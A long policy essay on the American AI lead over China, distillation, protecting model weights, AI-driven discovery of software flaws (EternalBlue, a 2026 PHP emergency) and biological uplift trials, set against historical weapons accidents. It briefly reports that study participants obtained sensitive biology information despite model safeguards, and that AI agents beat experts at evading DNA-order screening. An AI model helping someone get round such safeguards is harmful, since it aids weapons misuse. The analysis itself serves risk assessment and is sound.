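Abiri's evidence that AI leads collapse within months comes from Stanford University's AI Index for 2025. It used results from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The next edition called the gap "effectively closed", although an Anthropic model led by 2.7% in March 2026, according to Business Today (2026).

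These percentages are less informative than they look because Arena scores, like chess ratings, have an arbitrary zero point, so only the difference between two scores matters. The leading models scored roughly 1,400 in early 2025, so a 1.7% lead was about 23 points, which means people preferred the American model's answer about 53% of the time. Many of their questions were probably too easy to show which model was better at research or hacking.

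The size of the measured lead can depend heavily on the test. On LiveBench, another set of tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 in September 2026, compared with 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at about 3%, down from about 15% earlier in the year. Yet in October the same DeepSeek model had little more than half the leading model's score on the Artificial Analysis index.

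Estimates in months are easier to use. Testers find the older American model that a new Chinese model matches, then count the months between the two releases. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months. CAISI is not neutral, but its figure is more convincing because it chose its tests before seeing the results, and some of the tests were private, so developers could not train their models on those questions.

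The table also includes estimates from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the research group Epoch AI, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Open-weight models have public weights, and most of the best ones are Chinese.

| Models behind the American or closed frontier | Gap in months | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
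| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 | CAISI |
| Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 overall, 4 on hacking | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only | 4 to 7 | AISI |

AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months on hacking through most of 2025, so Chinese developers seemed to be catching up. But Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. The United States has kept its overall lead since 2023, but it has to keep inventing to stay ahead because Chinese models have usually matched each new American ability within four to eight months.

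The timing of releases makes the gap look more erratic than it is. A Chinese company moves closer to the frontier when it releases a model, then falls back until its next release. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the Artificial Analysis ranking in July 2026, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that an American lead of six to 12 months might have collapsed. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that K3 had dropped to ninth by September. Qian observes that people kept describing China as catching up during a year when its models consistently trailed in evaluations.

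K3 was also much weaker at hacking than its general ranking suggested. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes 41 tasks in which models tried to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The best models gained full control of the target program in 20 tasks on average, and K3 in none. In an attack on a simulated company network, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which only four publicly released closed models had done before.

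These comparisons use public models, and a government may have access to better ones. On the same type of attack-building task, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at about 21%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 41%, and Mythos Preview at 57%. Anthropic had kept Mythos off the general market for months, so American agencies with early access could have had a larger lead than release dates suggest. Chinese laboratories may also have unreleased models.

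### How followers catch up

A follower knows which ideas work, and often how to implement them. In September 2024, OpenAI showed that training a model to reason at length before answering made it much better at mathematics and coding. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, its own reasoning model, with public weights and a paper explaining the training. American companies could then learn from DeepSeek. Publishing weights spreads abilities even faster, because recipients don't have to train a model themselves, but it also makes those abilities available to criminals.

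Experts carry knowledge with them when they change jobs, such as which experiments failed, and this is much harder for employers to protect than documents. Wu Yonghui, a senior researcher at Google for many years, moved to the Chinese company ByteDance in 2025 to lead AI research. After the Second World War, British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos went home and helped build a British bomb, although Congress had cut off nuclear cooperation.

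Falling costs help as well, because a follower can wait for a new ability to become cheap before buying or building an equivalent.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, is the way of catching up that American companies complain about most. It saves a developer from working out good answers itself, but a model that only imitates another will not get far ahead of it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its K3 model and credits architectural changes.

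Safeguards against distillation seem to be at least partly working. They have slowed Moonshot and helped delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, according to people familiar with the companies. But Moonshot has reportedly started distilling Google's and Meta's models instead, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to copy. A country is therefore only as well protected against distillation as its least careful leading company.

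Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects these safeguards to have an effect sooner than limits on computing power. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), he explains that distillation mainly helps with post-training, which improves an existing model at particular tasks. A new flagship model first needs pretraining, which builds its basic abilities and takes enormous computing power.

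### China's shortage of chips

Chips limit Chinese AI developers much as uranium once limited Soviet bomb-makers. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent time on American chips in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, data centres outside the United States have needed an American licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is roughly equivalent to 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, introduced in 2022. Some operators that already provided such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

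Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents much of its computing power abroad. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that the usual six months between its major releases could stretch to 12 or more if it lost all of that access. If each new model still started equally close to the frontier, doubling the interval would put Moonshot about three months further behind on average, because it would wait longer for each replacement. Its next flagship might not appear until the middle of 2027.

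Other Chinese developers are in a better position. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that many train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips, and that Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to use its Ascend processors. He expects it to become clear in 2027 whether Chinese chips can support long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. The shortage of chips also gives developers a reason to make their models more efficient. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, released in November, has 750 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), but the company says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large.

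US chip controls could shorten the American lead in the long run by giving Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy domestic chips. If those chips became good enough, Washington could no longer use the controls to constrain Chinese AI development. That would probably take years. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* called the combined pressure a "total lockdown" in the short term, and the United States may meanwhile add several months to its lead without weakening its own safeguards.

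### Whether a few months could be decisive

A lead of seven months would matter much more if AI greatly accelerated research. Rendall and colleagues quote the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade" is likely if AI development continues without an agreed slowdown. At ten times the normal speed, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress. That is a serious advantage, but Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive one was the Gulf War, where the technological gap was 20 to 30 years. For a six-month lead to match that gap, progress would have to be 40 to 60 times faster than normal.

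Even with a technological lead, a country would have to turn its inventions into weapons before its rival caught up, which the United States failed to do on a large scale in the 1940s. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon doubts even superintelligence could easily overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces. Other analysts expect spies to wipe out any advantage quickly.

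Hacking tools, unlike physical weapons, don't need to be built in a factory. A country that had the best AI model for hacking for six months could enter a rival's networks and copy its secrets. Those secrets would remain useful after the rival had an equally good model, and some of the hidden access to its networks might survive too. A temporary lead could therefore bring a lasting gain, though one far short of a decisive advantage.

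The lead might also grow. If AI systems did most AI research, the country with more chips could run more of them. Suppose the United States and China had equally good models, but the United States could run five times as many copies. It would probably improve its next model faster, and China would fall further behind with each generation. So China's chip shortage could make an American lead last, which is the best reason to doubt that the pattern of the past three years will continue.

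Measurements so far show little sign that rapid self-improvement is stretching the American lead. In May 2026, CAISI's results suggested a widening gap, but the Artificial Analysis index showed a roughly steady one, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Most estimates of the lead in months also predate August to October, when, according to METR, Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before. If self-improvement is going to stretch the lead, the effect should become visible in 2027.

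Even if the lead grows, two months saved on testing would decide the contest only if the United States could dominate China with those extra months but not without them. Otherwise, the United States gains two more months of the usual benefits of a lead, such as better intelligence, and has to weigh them against the added risk.

### Guarding the weights

Theft could quickly erase a lead. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The thief would get the finished model without paying for the research or training. It would still need chips to run the model and might not understand how to build the next one, though a stolen model that could do AI research might help with that.

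This is why even a supporter of racing who cares only about staying ahead has reason to guard the model weights. Suppose, to use invented figures, a country has an eight-month lead and could gain another month by relaxing security. If that raised the chance of a theft that wiped out the lead from 10% to 30%, the expected loss from the original lead alone would rise by 1.6 months, which is more than the month gained.

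Companies that want to stop distillation have to detect suspicious accounts, hide the model's detailed reasoning or limit who can use it. Delaying public release also helps, because outsiders can't distill a model until they have access to it. A safety review before release may therefore make a lead last longer.

Security against theft involves similar compromises. Companies can give fewer employees access to the weights, require two people to approve sensitive actions, and limit how quickly data can leave the computers that store them. At 100 kilobytes a second, copying a terabyte would take almost four months, which gives security staff time to notice. These precautions make research less convenient, and they can't stop an employee from taking valuable ideas. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the chips and software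 in the company's AI data centres, rather than model weights.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the leading laboratories would withstand an attack by a determined government. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND Corporation study, defined five levels of security and concluded that the highest, meant to stop the most capable states, would take years to reach and probably require government help. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop most criminal groups but did not claim to be safe from the most sophisticated state attackers. Companies have announced further improvements since then, but they publish few results that would let outsiders judge them. OpenAI's hurried work on its research systems in August 2026 suggests that even a leading developer had left important gaps.

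## What happens when attackers obtain the technology

A thief who copies a model's weights can erase the owner's lead and also use the model against the country that built it, or pass it to someone else who will. The United States lost a hacking tool this way in the 2010s, and a European consortium lost its centrifuge designs in the 1970s.

### EternalBlue

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence, found a flaw in how Windows computers share files. It built a tool called EternalBlue that used the flaw to take over vulnerable computers across a network, without anyone clicking on anything. The agency reportedly used EternalBlue for more than five years, and kept the flaw secret from Microsoft because a fix would have made the tool much less useful.

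A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then obtained the tool, though nobody has publicly established how. The NSA warned Microsoft but not the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. Within weeks, attackers had used one of the leaked tools to infect more than 400,000 computers, according to Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017).

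WannaCry began to spread on 12 May. It locked a computer's files, demanded a ransom, and used EternalBlue to spread to other machines by itself. It hit 200,000 to 300,000 computers in at least 150 countries and forced English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. *Here's one tally of the losses from WannaCry cyberattack* (Johnson, 2017) reports an estimate from the security company KnowBe4 of over $1 billion in damage in the first four days. Other estimates reach $8 billion. All of them are rough, and KnowBe4 sells protection against such attacks.

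NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian military intelligence hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It then spread through company networks using EternalBlue and a second leaked NSA tool, along with passwords it found on infected machines. It badly damaged the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drugmaker Merck, among many others. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion.

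So an American tool helped North Korea and Russia harm American companies and an ally's hospitals. The NSA doesn't deserve all the blame. NotPetya used stolen passwords to reach even computers that had Microsoft's fix, and many other victims had not installed the fix. The intelligence the NSA gathered with the tool may also have been very valuable. But if the NSA had protected the tool better, it would have kept gathering that intelligence, and others would not have obtained the tool.

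Fortune (2017) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the loss of EternalBlue to the theft of Tomahawk missiles. A thief can fire each missile only once, but anyone could copy EternalBlue. However, a software fix protects every machine that installs it against all of those copies.

### A. Q. Khan's centrifuges

Gas centrifuges enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. In the 1970s Urenco, a consortium of Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany, had some of the best designs. The United States had insisted in the 1960s that centrifuge work be kept secret, partly because it feared a foreigner would get access to it, according to Nonproarchive's *Part 1* (2021).

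In 1972, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch company that worked for Urenco. Security at Urenco's plant in Almelo was relaxed. The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* recounts that workers without full clearance regularly passed through the centrifuge building, which had a snack shop, and that nobody minded Khan walking around with a notebook. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers. A Dutch court later convicted him in his absence, but an appeal court overturned the verdict.

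Khan used what he had learned to build Pakistan's enrichment programme, buying many of the parts abroad. In 1987 he offered to sell Iran centrifuge designs and a starter kit of components for $3 million, according to The New World. The CIA knew about the sale by 1989, but its analysts thought it was a one-off or had led nowhere. But Khan remained Iran's main nuclear supplier throughout the 1990s.

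North Korea was another customer. Libya bought designs for centrifuges and a warhead, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nonproliferation* describes as close to a "turn-key" package. In October 2003, Western governments intercepted thousands of centrifuge parts bound for Libya aboard the ship BBC China. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later.

The sale to Iran came twelve years after the theft, and the interception almost 28 years after it. Even with Khan's help, Libya never got a working enrichment plant, because it lacked the engineers and factories to build one. Someone who stole a hacking model would need chips to run it but could start using it almost at once. Governments might have days to react, compared with the decades they had to stop Khan.

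Pakistan had started its bomb programme before the theft and might have succeeded without it. Iran and Libya seem less likely to have got centrifuges so cheaply without it. Neither Urenco nor the NSA was in an all-out race, so these cases are evidence about poor security more than about haste. But checking who entered a centrifuge hall would have delayed Urenco very little.

### Software flaws found by AI

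AI now finds large numbers of software flaws. Public records gained 48,150 new flaws in all of 2025. By 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for the year, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). In June, an international association of security teams expected about 66,000 for 2026. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, although better record-keeping explains some of it, as Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) notes.

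Attackers use only about 1.4% of recorded security flaws, and that share has stayed steady, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). They are no more likely to use flaws found by AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, VulnCheck confirmed attacks using 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%.

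A steady share of a much larger total still means more attacks. VulnCheck added nearly 500 flaws to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of the year and had added 1,363 by mid-November, so the pace rose from about 80 a month to about 190. Some of the new entries may be old attacks that VulnCheck only recently recorded. But Google, which counts differently, also found an increase, from 10.5 exploited flaws a month in 2025 to 18 a month in 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026)). The US government's list had shown no rise by July.

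Attackers are also getting faster. Half of the exploited flaws on VulnCheck's list came under attack within 80 days of publication in early 2026, compared with 120 days in 2025. When VulnCheck published flaws in a supermarket refrigeration controller, the first attempted attack came an hour and 40 minutes after they appeared in the US database. The manufacturer no longer issues fixes for it, so owners could only disconnect the controller from the internet or replace it.

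The same models help defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model to selected companies and open-source developers so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. By July these partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Mozilla fixed 271 bugs for a single version of Firefox. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reports that Google fixed 433 bugs in one Chrome update and had found 401 of them itself.

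Flaws take much longer to fix in software maintained by a few volunteers. Anthropic identified 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, but had confirmed fixes for only 629, about 12%, by the end of November (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026)). Maintainers also need time to check the reports. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

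### The PHP emergency

In August 2026, researchers at the security company Calif, with help from an AI model, found two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. PHP's developers planned a coordinated release of the fix, but details leaked two days early, so they rushed it out on 21 October. Britain's cyber security agency told organisations that couldn't install the fix to take their systems offline. London's Metropolitan Police and parts of the Dutch government did so, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026).

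Attackers made millions of attempts to exploit the PHP2Shell flaw within about a day. Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil* (2026) reported that more than 34.4 million PHP installations were still vulnerable on 23 October. Yet three weeks after the fix, security companies had confirmed only a few break-ins. In the worst known campaign, attackers took over 24 firewalls, two of which belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government.

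The attack was hard to repeat because it needed adjusting for each target. The security company Hacktron tested whether AI could make those adjustments. Its *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* (2026) reports that frontier models adapted the attack to a new target in hours, while the open models it tried failed. Hacktron expects that gap to narrow.

PHP was badly prepared. Its foundation had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, and its developers had known about the underlying problem for two years. About 73% of installations ran versions that no longer received official support (Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026)).

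For now, the evidence slightly favours defenders, mainly where a well-staffed company maintains the software and its customers update quickly. VulnCheck's researcher Patrick Garrity reached a similar view from early 2026 data, but the pace of attacks has increased since then, which is a reason for caution. Google's Francis deSouza expects AI to eventually make software harder to attack, but warns of a dangerous period while developers repair old code (deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*). Defenders have also benefited from a safeguard, since Anthropic let them use Mythos before the public could.

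### How much AI helps with biological weapons

No software update can protect people from a new disease, so defenders have less room for error in biology. Researchers measure "uplift", or how much better people do with AI than with the internet alone. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the main trials. Two of the largest appeared in February 2026. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues) tested laboratory work, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues) tested work on a computer.

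| Study | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, assigned at random | Eight weeks of practical laboratory work | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |

Part of the explanation is probably that AI can supply knowledge but not manual skill. But so few people finished the laboratory tasks that a moderate benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

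The mid-2025 models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found from the participants' conversations and notebooks that many had failed because they followed a wrong plan. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. A repeat of the trial might therefore find a larger benefit, but nobody has published one on that scale.

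In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices using AI models beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, and the models often did even better on their own. Almost 90% of participants said they had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. However, making a weapon requires much more than answering questions correctly.

Sceptics add that very few people want to commit such an attack, and that those who do rarely have the expertise (Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*). This is reassuring about the current risk, but AI could make lack of expertise less of a barrier. As a hypothetical example, if an attack that kills a million people had a 0.1% chance of happening each year, making it 1.4 times as likely would add an average of 400 deaths a year, and making it four times as likely would add 3,000.

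### Would attackers get it anyway?

A supporter of the speed-first view can argue that one country's restraint protects nobody, because open-weight models are only months behind the frontier. This argument has some merit. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) acknowledges that releasing a new open model adds little risk if it can do only what other models already do cheaply.

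But a few months can matter a great deal to defenders. Microsoft released its fix only two months before WannaCry, and it protected everyone who installed it in time. If foreign open models are six months behind, releasing every new American model without limits means criminals always have today's best model instead of one from six months ago. In the PHP emergency, that could have determined whether attackers adapted the attack in hours or failed to adapt it.

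The foreign supply also depends partly on what the leading country does. Careless American releases make distillation easier and can help the next Chinese model arrive sooner. China also may not keep giving its best models away. According to CNAS, Beijing has announced draft export controls that may signal a retreat from open weights.

Risk can also build up gradually when developers judge each release against what is already available. The American company Reflection judged the risk of its open-weight Beam model partly by testing whether it helped novices more than China's Kimi K3 did in a biological planning trial, but the trial was too small to give a statistically significant result (*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026)). The next developer can compare its model with Beam, and even if each model adds very little risk, the last in the series could be far more dangerous than the first.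 Users can also retrain an open model to remove its safeguards, and tests at release may miss the resulting risk.

The speed-first reply holds only for abilities that open models already have. Once anyone can download a model that does a task, blocking American models from doing it mostly inconveniences honest users. Developers could relax those limits as open models catch up and keep strict limits on new abilities.

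### Safeguards that still work

Giving defenders early access is useful even if attackers catch up within months. Anthropic's programme now has three levels, and the least restricted models go only to organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids. A small hospital won't qualify, but it benefits if its software supplier does. Somebody still has to write the fixes, and the hospital has to install them. Given what happened with PHP, paying more people to maintain widely used open-source software looks like a cheap way to make a country safer. Replacing unsupported systems would cost more, but giving defenders access to AI won't protect machines that nobody updates.

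In biology, ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes nine layers of defence. Limits on information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but other states have their own laboratories and scientists, so governments mostly have to deter them. Screening synthetic DNA orders remains useful, but it will need constant improvement because AI agents have already outperformed the median expert at evading it in tests, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

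Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will work on preventing misuse and on discovering medicines and vaccines faster. New vaccines and better disease monitoring can take years, so governments need to start on them well before an open model can help an amateur make a weapon.

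## Accidents in programmes built in a hurry

A dangerous technology can harm its owner even when no thief or enemy is involved. Shortcuts caused the explosion of the Soviet R-16 missile and may have contributed to the loss of the American submarine Thresher. Nuclear weapons have a longer record of accidents. The US Department of Defense has acknowledged 32 serious accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, about one a year. None caused a nuclear explosion, but several killed airmen or scattered radioactive material.

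This record doesn't show how much of the danger came from haste. Measuring that would require a list of hurried and unhurried programmes with every accident in each, and secrecy makes such a list almost impossible to compile. Individual cases are still useful, because investigators can often work out what went wrong and what the missing precaution would have required.

### Could a bomb ignite the air?

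In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. The energy released would heat more air, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who later led the theory division at Los Alamos, thought this very unlikely. But *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists couldn't settle the question with data before the first test in July 1945.

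They could still compare the rate at which fusion would add energy to the hot air with the rate at which electrons would lose energy as X-rays. Most of the X-rays would escape because air is transparent to them. If the losses were always greater, the reaction would die out. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a 1946 report, making deliberately pessimistic assumptions about how often nitrogen nuclei reacted and how much energy they released. Even so, the losses exceeded the energy from fusion at every temperature. The margin fell to a factor of about 1.6, but only at temperatures far beyond what the bombs of the time could produce.

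In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee measured the reaction and found it even less likely than the report had assumed. The calculation had been right, but the measurements came years after the test in July 1945. Shortly before the test, Enrico Fermi was jokingly taking bets on whether it would destroy the world. There was also pressure not to wait. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) points out that a delay would have left President Truman starting talks at Potsdam without knowing whether he had a working bomb.

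Arthur Compton reportedly said later that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Bethe denied that there had ever been a real chance. With about 2.3 billion people alive, a risk of three in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. A few scientists decided whether to accept that risk for everyone, and almost nobody else knew about it.

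### Castle Bravo

If a calculation puts the risk of an accident at three in a million, but one in a thousand such calculations contains a serious mistake, the chance of a mistake matters far more than the estimate. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a paper about the safety of particle accelerators, illustrates this problem with the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test, an example taken from Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg.

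The United States exploded the Bravo device at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. Its designers expected about 6 megatons, equal to 6 million tons of TNT, and got 15. Lithium-7 made up more than half of the lithium in the fuel, but modern calculations at Los Alamos, and a separate check at the Livermore laboratory, show that it added little to the explosion. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, reject the usual explanation for the larger yield, which is that the designers had overlooked its reactions.

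Bates and Chadwick suspect another fault in the original calculations, but they think the real cause may never be fully understood. Weapons work was moving so fast that few documents explain how the designers resolved the discrepancy. Bravo is still a good example of a failed prediction, and it shows how a hurried programme can leave too few records to learn from the failure.

Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) conclude in *Castle Bravo*, an official history, that fallout would have reached the inhabited atolls even if the explosion had been as small as expected. The larger explosion was therefore not the main reason people were hurt. The device stood on a coral reef, and the explosion threw up huge amounts of radioactive debris. The history also reports that Los Alamos had given 15 megatons as the upper limit for safety planning. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, planned for even more,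 which may have saved lives on the day.

American forces evacuated 236 islanders and 28 of their own personnel, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). People on two of the atolls waited about two days for help. Kunkle and Ristvet estimate that about 665 island residents received too much radiation. Fallout also hit the 23 crew of the Lucky Dragon, a Japanese fishing boat 14 miles outside the official danger area, and one of them died that September.

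Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, blamed the accident on an unexpected change in the wind, and *The Bravo Accident* repeats this. Kunkle and Ristvet show that the forecast was wrong by only about 10 degrees at the important heights, which was within the normal error. They worked for Los Alamos and a Pentagon agency, so they had some reason to defend the test. But their finding is unflattering to both employers, because it means the officials in charge couldn't blame bad luck.

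Haste was only partly to blame. The team was ready on 27 February, when the winds were slightly better, but its orders forbade a test before 1 March. It chose the reef over a barge because instruments could collect more data there. The most useful precaution would have been to move the islanders beforehand, as the Americans had done with the people of Ujelang Atoll before a 1952 test. That would have taken some ships and perhaps a few days.

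The accident damaged American interests as well as the islanders' health. The United States paid Japan $2 million and expanded the danger area tenfold. Protests against the fallout helped lead to the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued in 1954 that a halt to testing would cost the United States its advantage over the Soviet Union. By that reasoning, Bravo made the country's position worse.

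### Bombers on airborne alert

Around 1960 the US Air Force began keeping some nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. Three of these flights ended in well-known accidents.

| Place and date | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goldsboro, North Carolina, January 1961 | A bomber leaked fuel and broke up, dropping two hydrogen bombs | Three of the eight crew died; one bomb completed most of its arming steps |
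| Palomares, Spain, January 1966 | A bomber collided with the tanker refuelling it | Seven of the 11 airmen died; ordinary explosives in two of the four bombs went off and spread plutonium |
| Thule, Greenland, January 1968 | The crew abandoned a burning bomber near an American base | One of the seven crew died; explosives in the four bombs went off and spread plutonium over the sea ice |

The Air Force cut back these flights after Palomares and stopped carrying nuclear weapons on them soon after Thule. By then the country lost little by stopping, because Polaris submarines and missiles in underground silos could survive a surprise attack. Giving up the flights in 1961 would have been a much harder decision. A safety measure can therefore become easier to adopt over time, as a country finds substitutes for what it has to give up.

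In 1968, the Pentagon also required that a new weapon's chance of an accidental nuclear explosion be below one in a billion over its life in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a crash or fire. Engineers met this standard partly with "strong links", switches that block electricity until they receive a special signal, and "weak links", parts designed to fail early in a fire and disable the bomb. But older bombs stayed in service for years without these devices.

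### Weapons that always work and never work

A nuclear weapon should always work when a legitimate leader orders its use and never work otherwise, a conflict the political scientist Peter Feaver calls the "always/never dilemma". Extra switches and locks make an unwanted explosion less likely, but each is another part that could fail when the order comes.

The permissive action link, a coded lock on a nuclear weapon, was an attempt to satisfy both demands. Members of Congress who visited NATO bases in late 1960 found allied aircraft carrying American bombs, in some cases with a single American sentry to prevent their use. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered the locks for American nuclear weapons kept with NATO forces. Later versions disabled the weapon after several wrong attempts at the code.

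Some officers worried that the locks might jam, or that an attack on Washington might kill everyone who could send the codes. They also resented the suggestion that their own troops might disobey. Their technical worries were reasonable, since the safety wire in the Polaris warhead had probably turned most of one version into duds. If locks failed independently 1% of the time, a force of 1,000 weapons would lose about ten, a small loss, but losing the codes could disable the whole force at once.

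Giving the codes to several command posts reduced that danger, but it also gave more people the power to unlock the weapons. The Navy kept such locks off its missile submarines for decades and instead required several officers to act together. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said the Air Force had set the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977, which would have defeated the purpose of the codes. The Air Force has denied this.

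The locks greatly eased the dilemma. They also had a military benefit, because the United States could keep weapons near the front with less fear that an ally or a rogue officer would use them. But they did little to stop a bomb from going off in a fire. Preventing that required safer electrical parts and explosives.

### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city of more than a million people now called Yekaterinburg. At least 66 people died. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson later found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and estimated that less than a gram of spores had escaped.

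Ken Alibek, who later became a senior manager in the Soviet biological weapons programme, described the cause as he had heard it from others. Workers removed a clogged filter from a drying machine and left a note, but their supervisor didn't record it in the official log. The next shift started the machine, and nobody noticed the missing filter for several hours. If this is right, a switch that stopped the machine from running without its filter would have prevented the disaster at almost no cost.

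Soviet officials blamed the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak on contaminated meat and kept to that story until 1992. The lie made treatment harder, since doctors needed to know that their patients had breathed in anthrax. It also made other laboratories less able to learn from the mistake. Alibek's account describes routine carelessness more than a rush to meet a deadline, so the accident is better evidence about the risks of secrecy than about the risks of working in a hurry.

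### Are accidents normal?

Some researchers think better management could prevent most such failures. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are rare but inevitable, even with better management, in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly linked. The complexity means nobody can foresee every combination of small faults, and the tight links let one failure spread to the next before anyone can step in.

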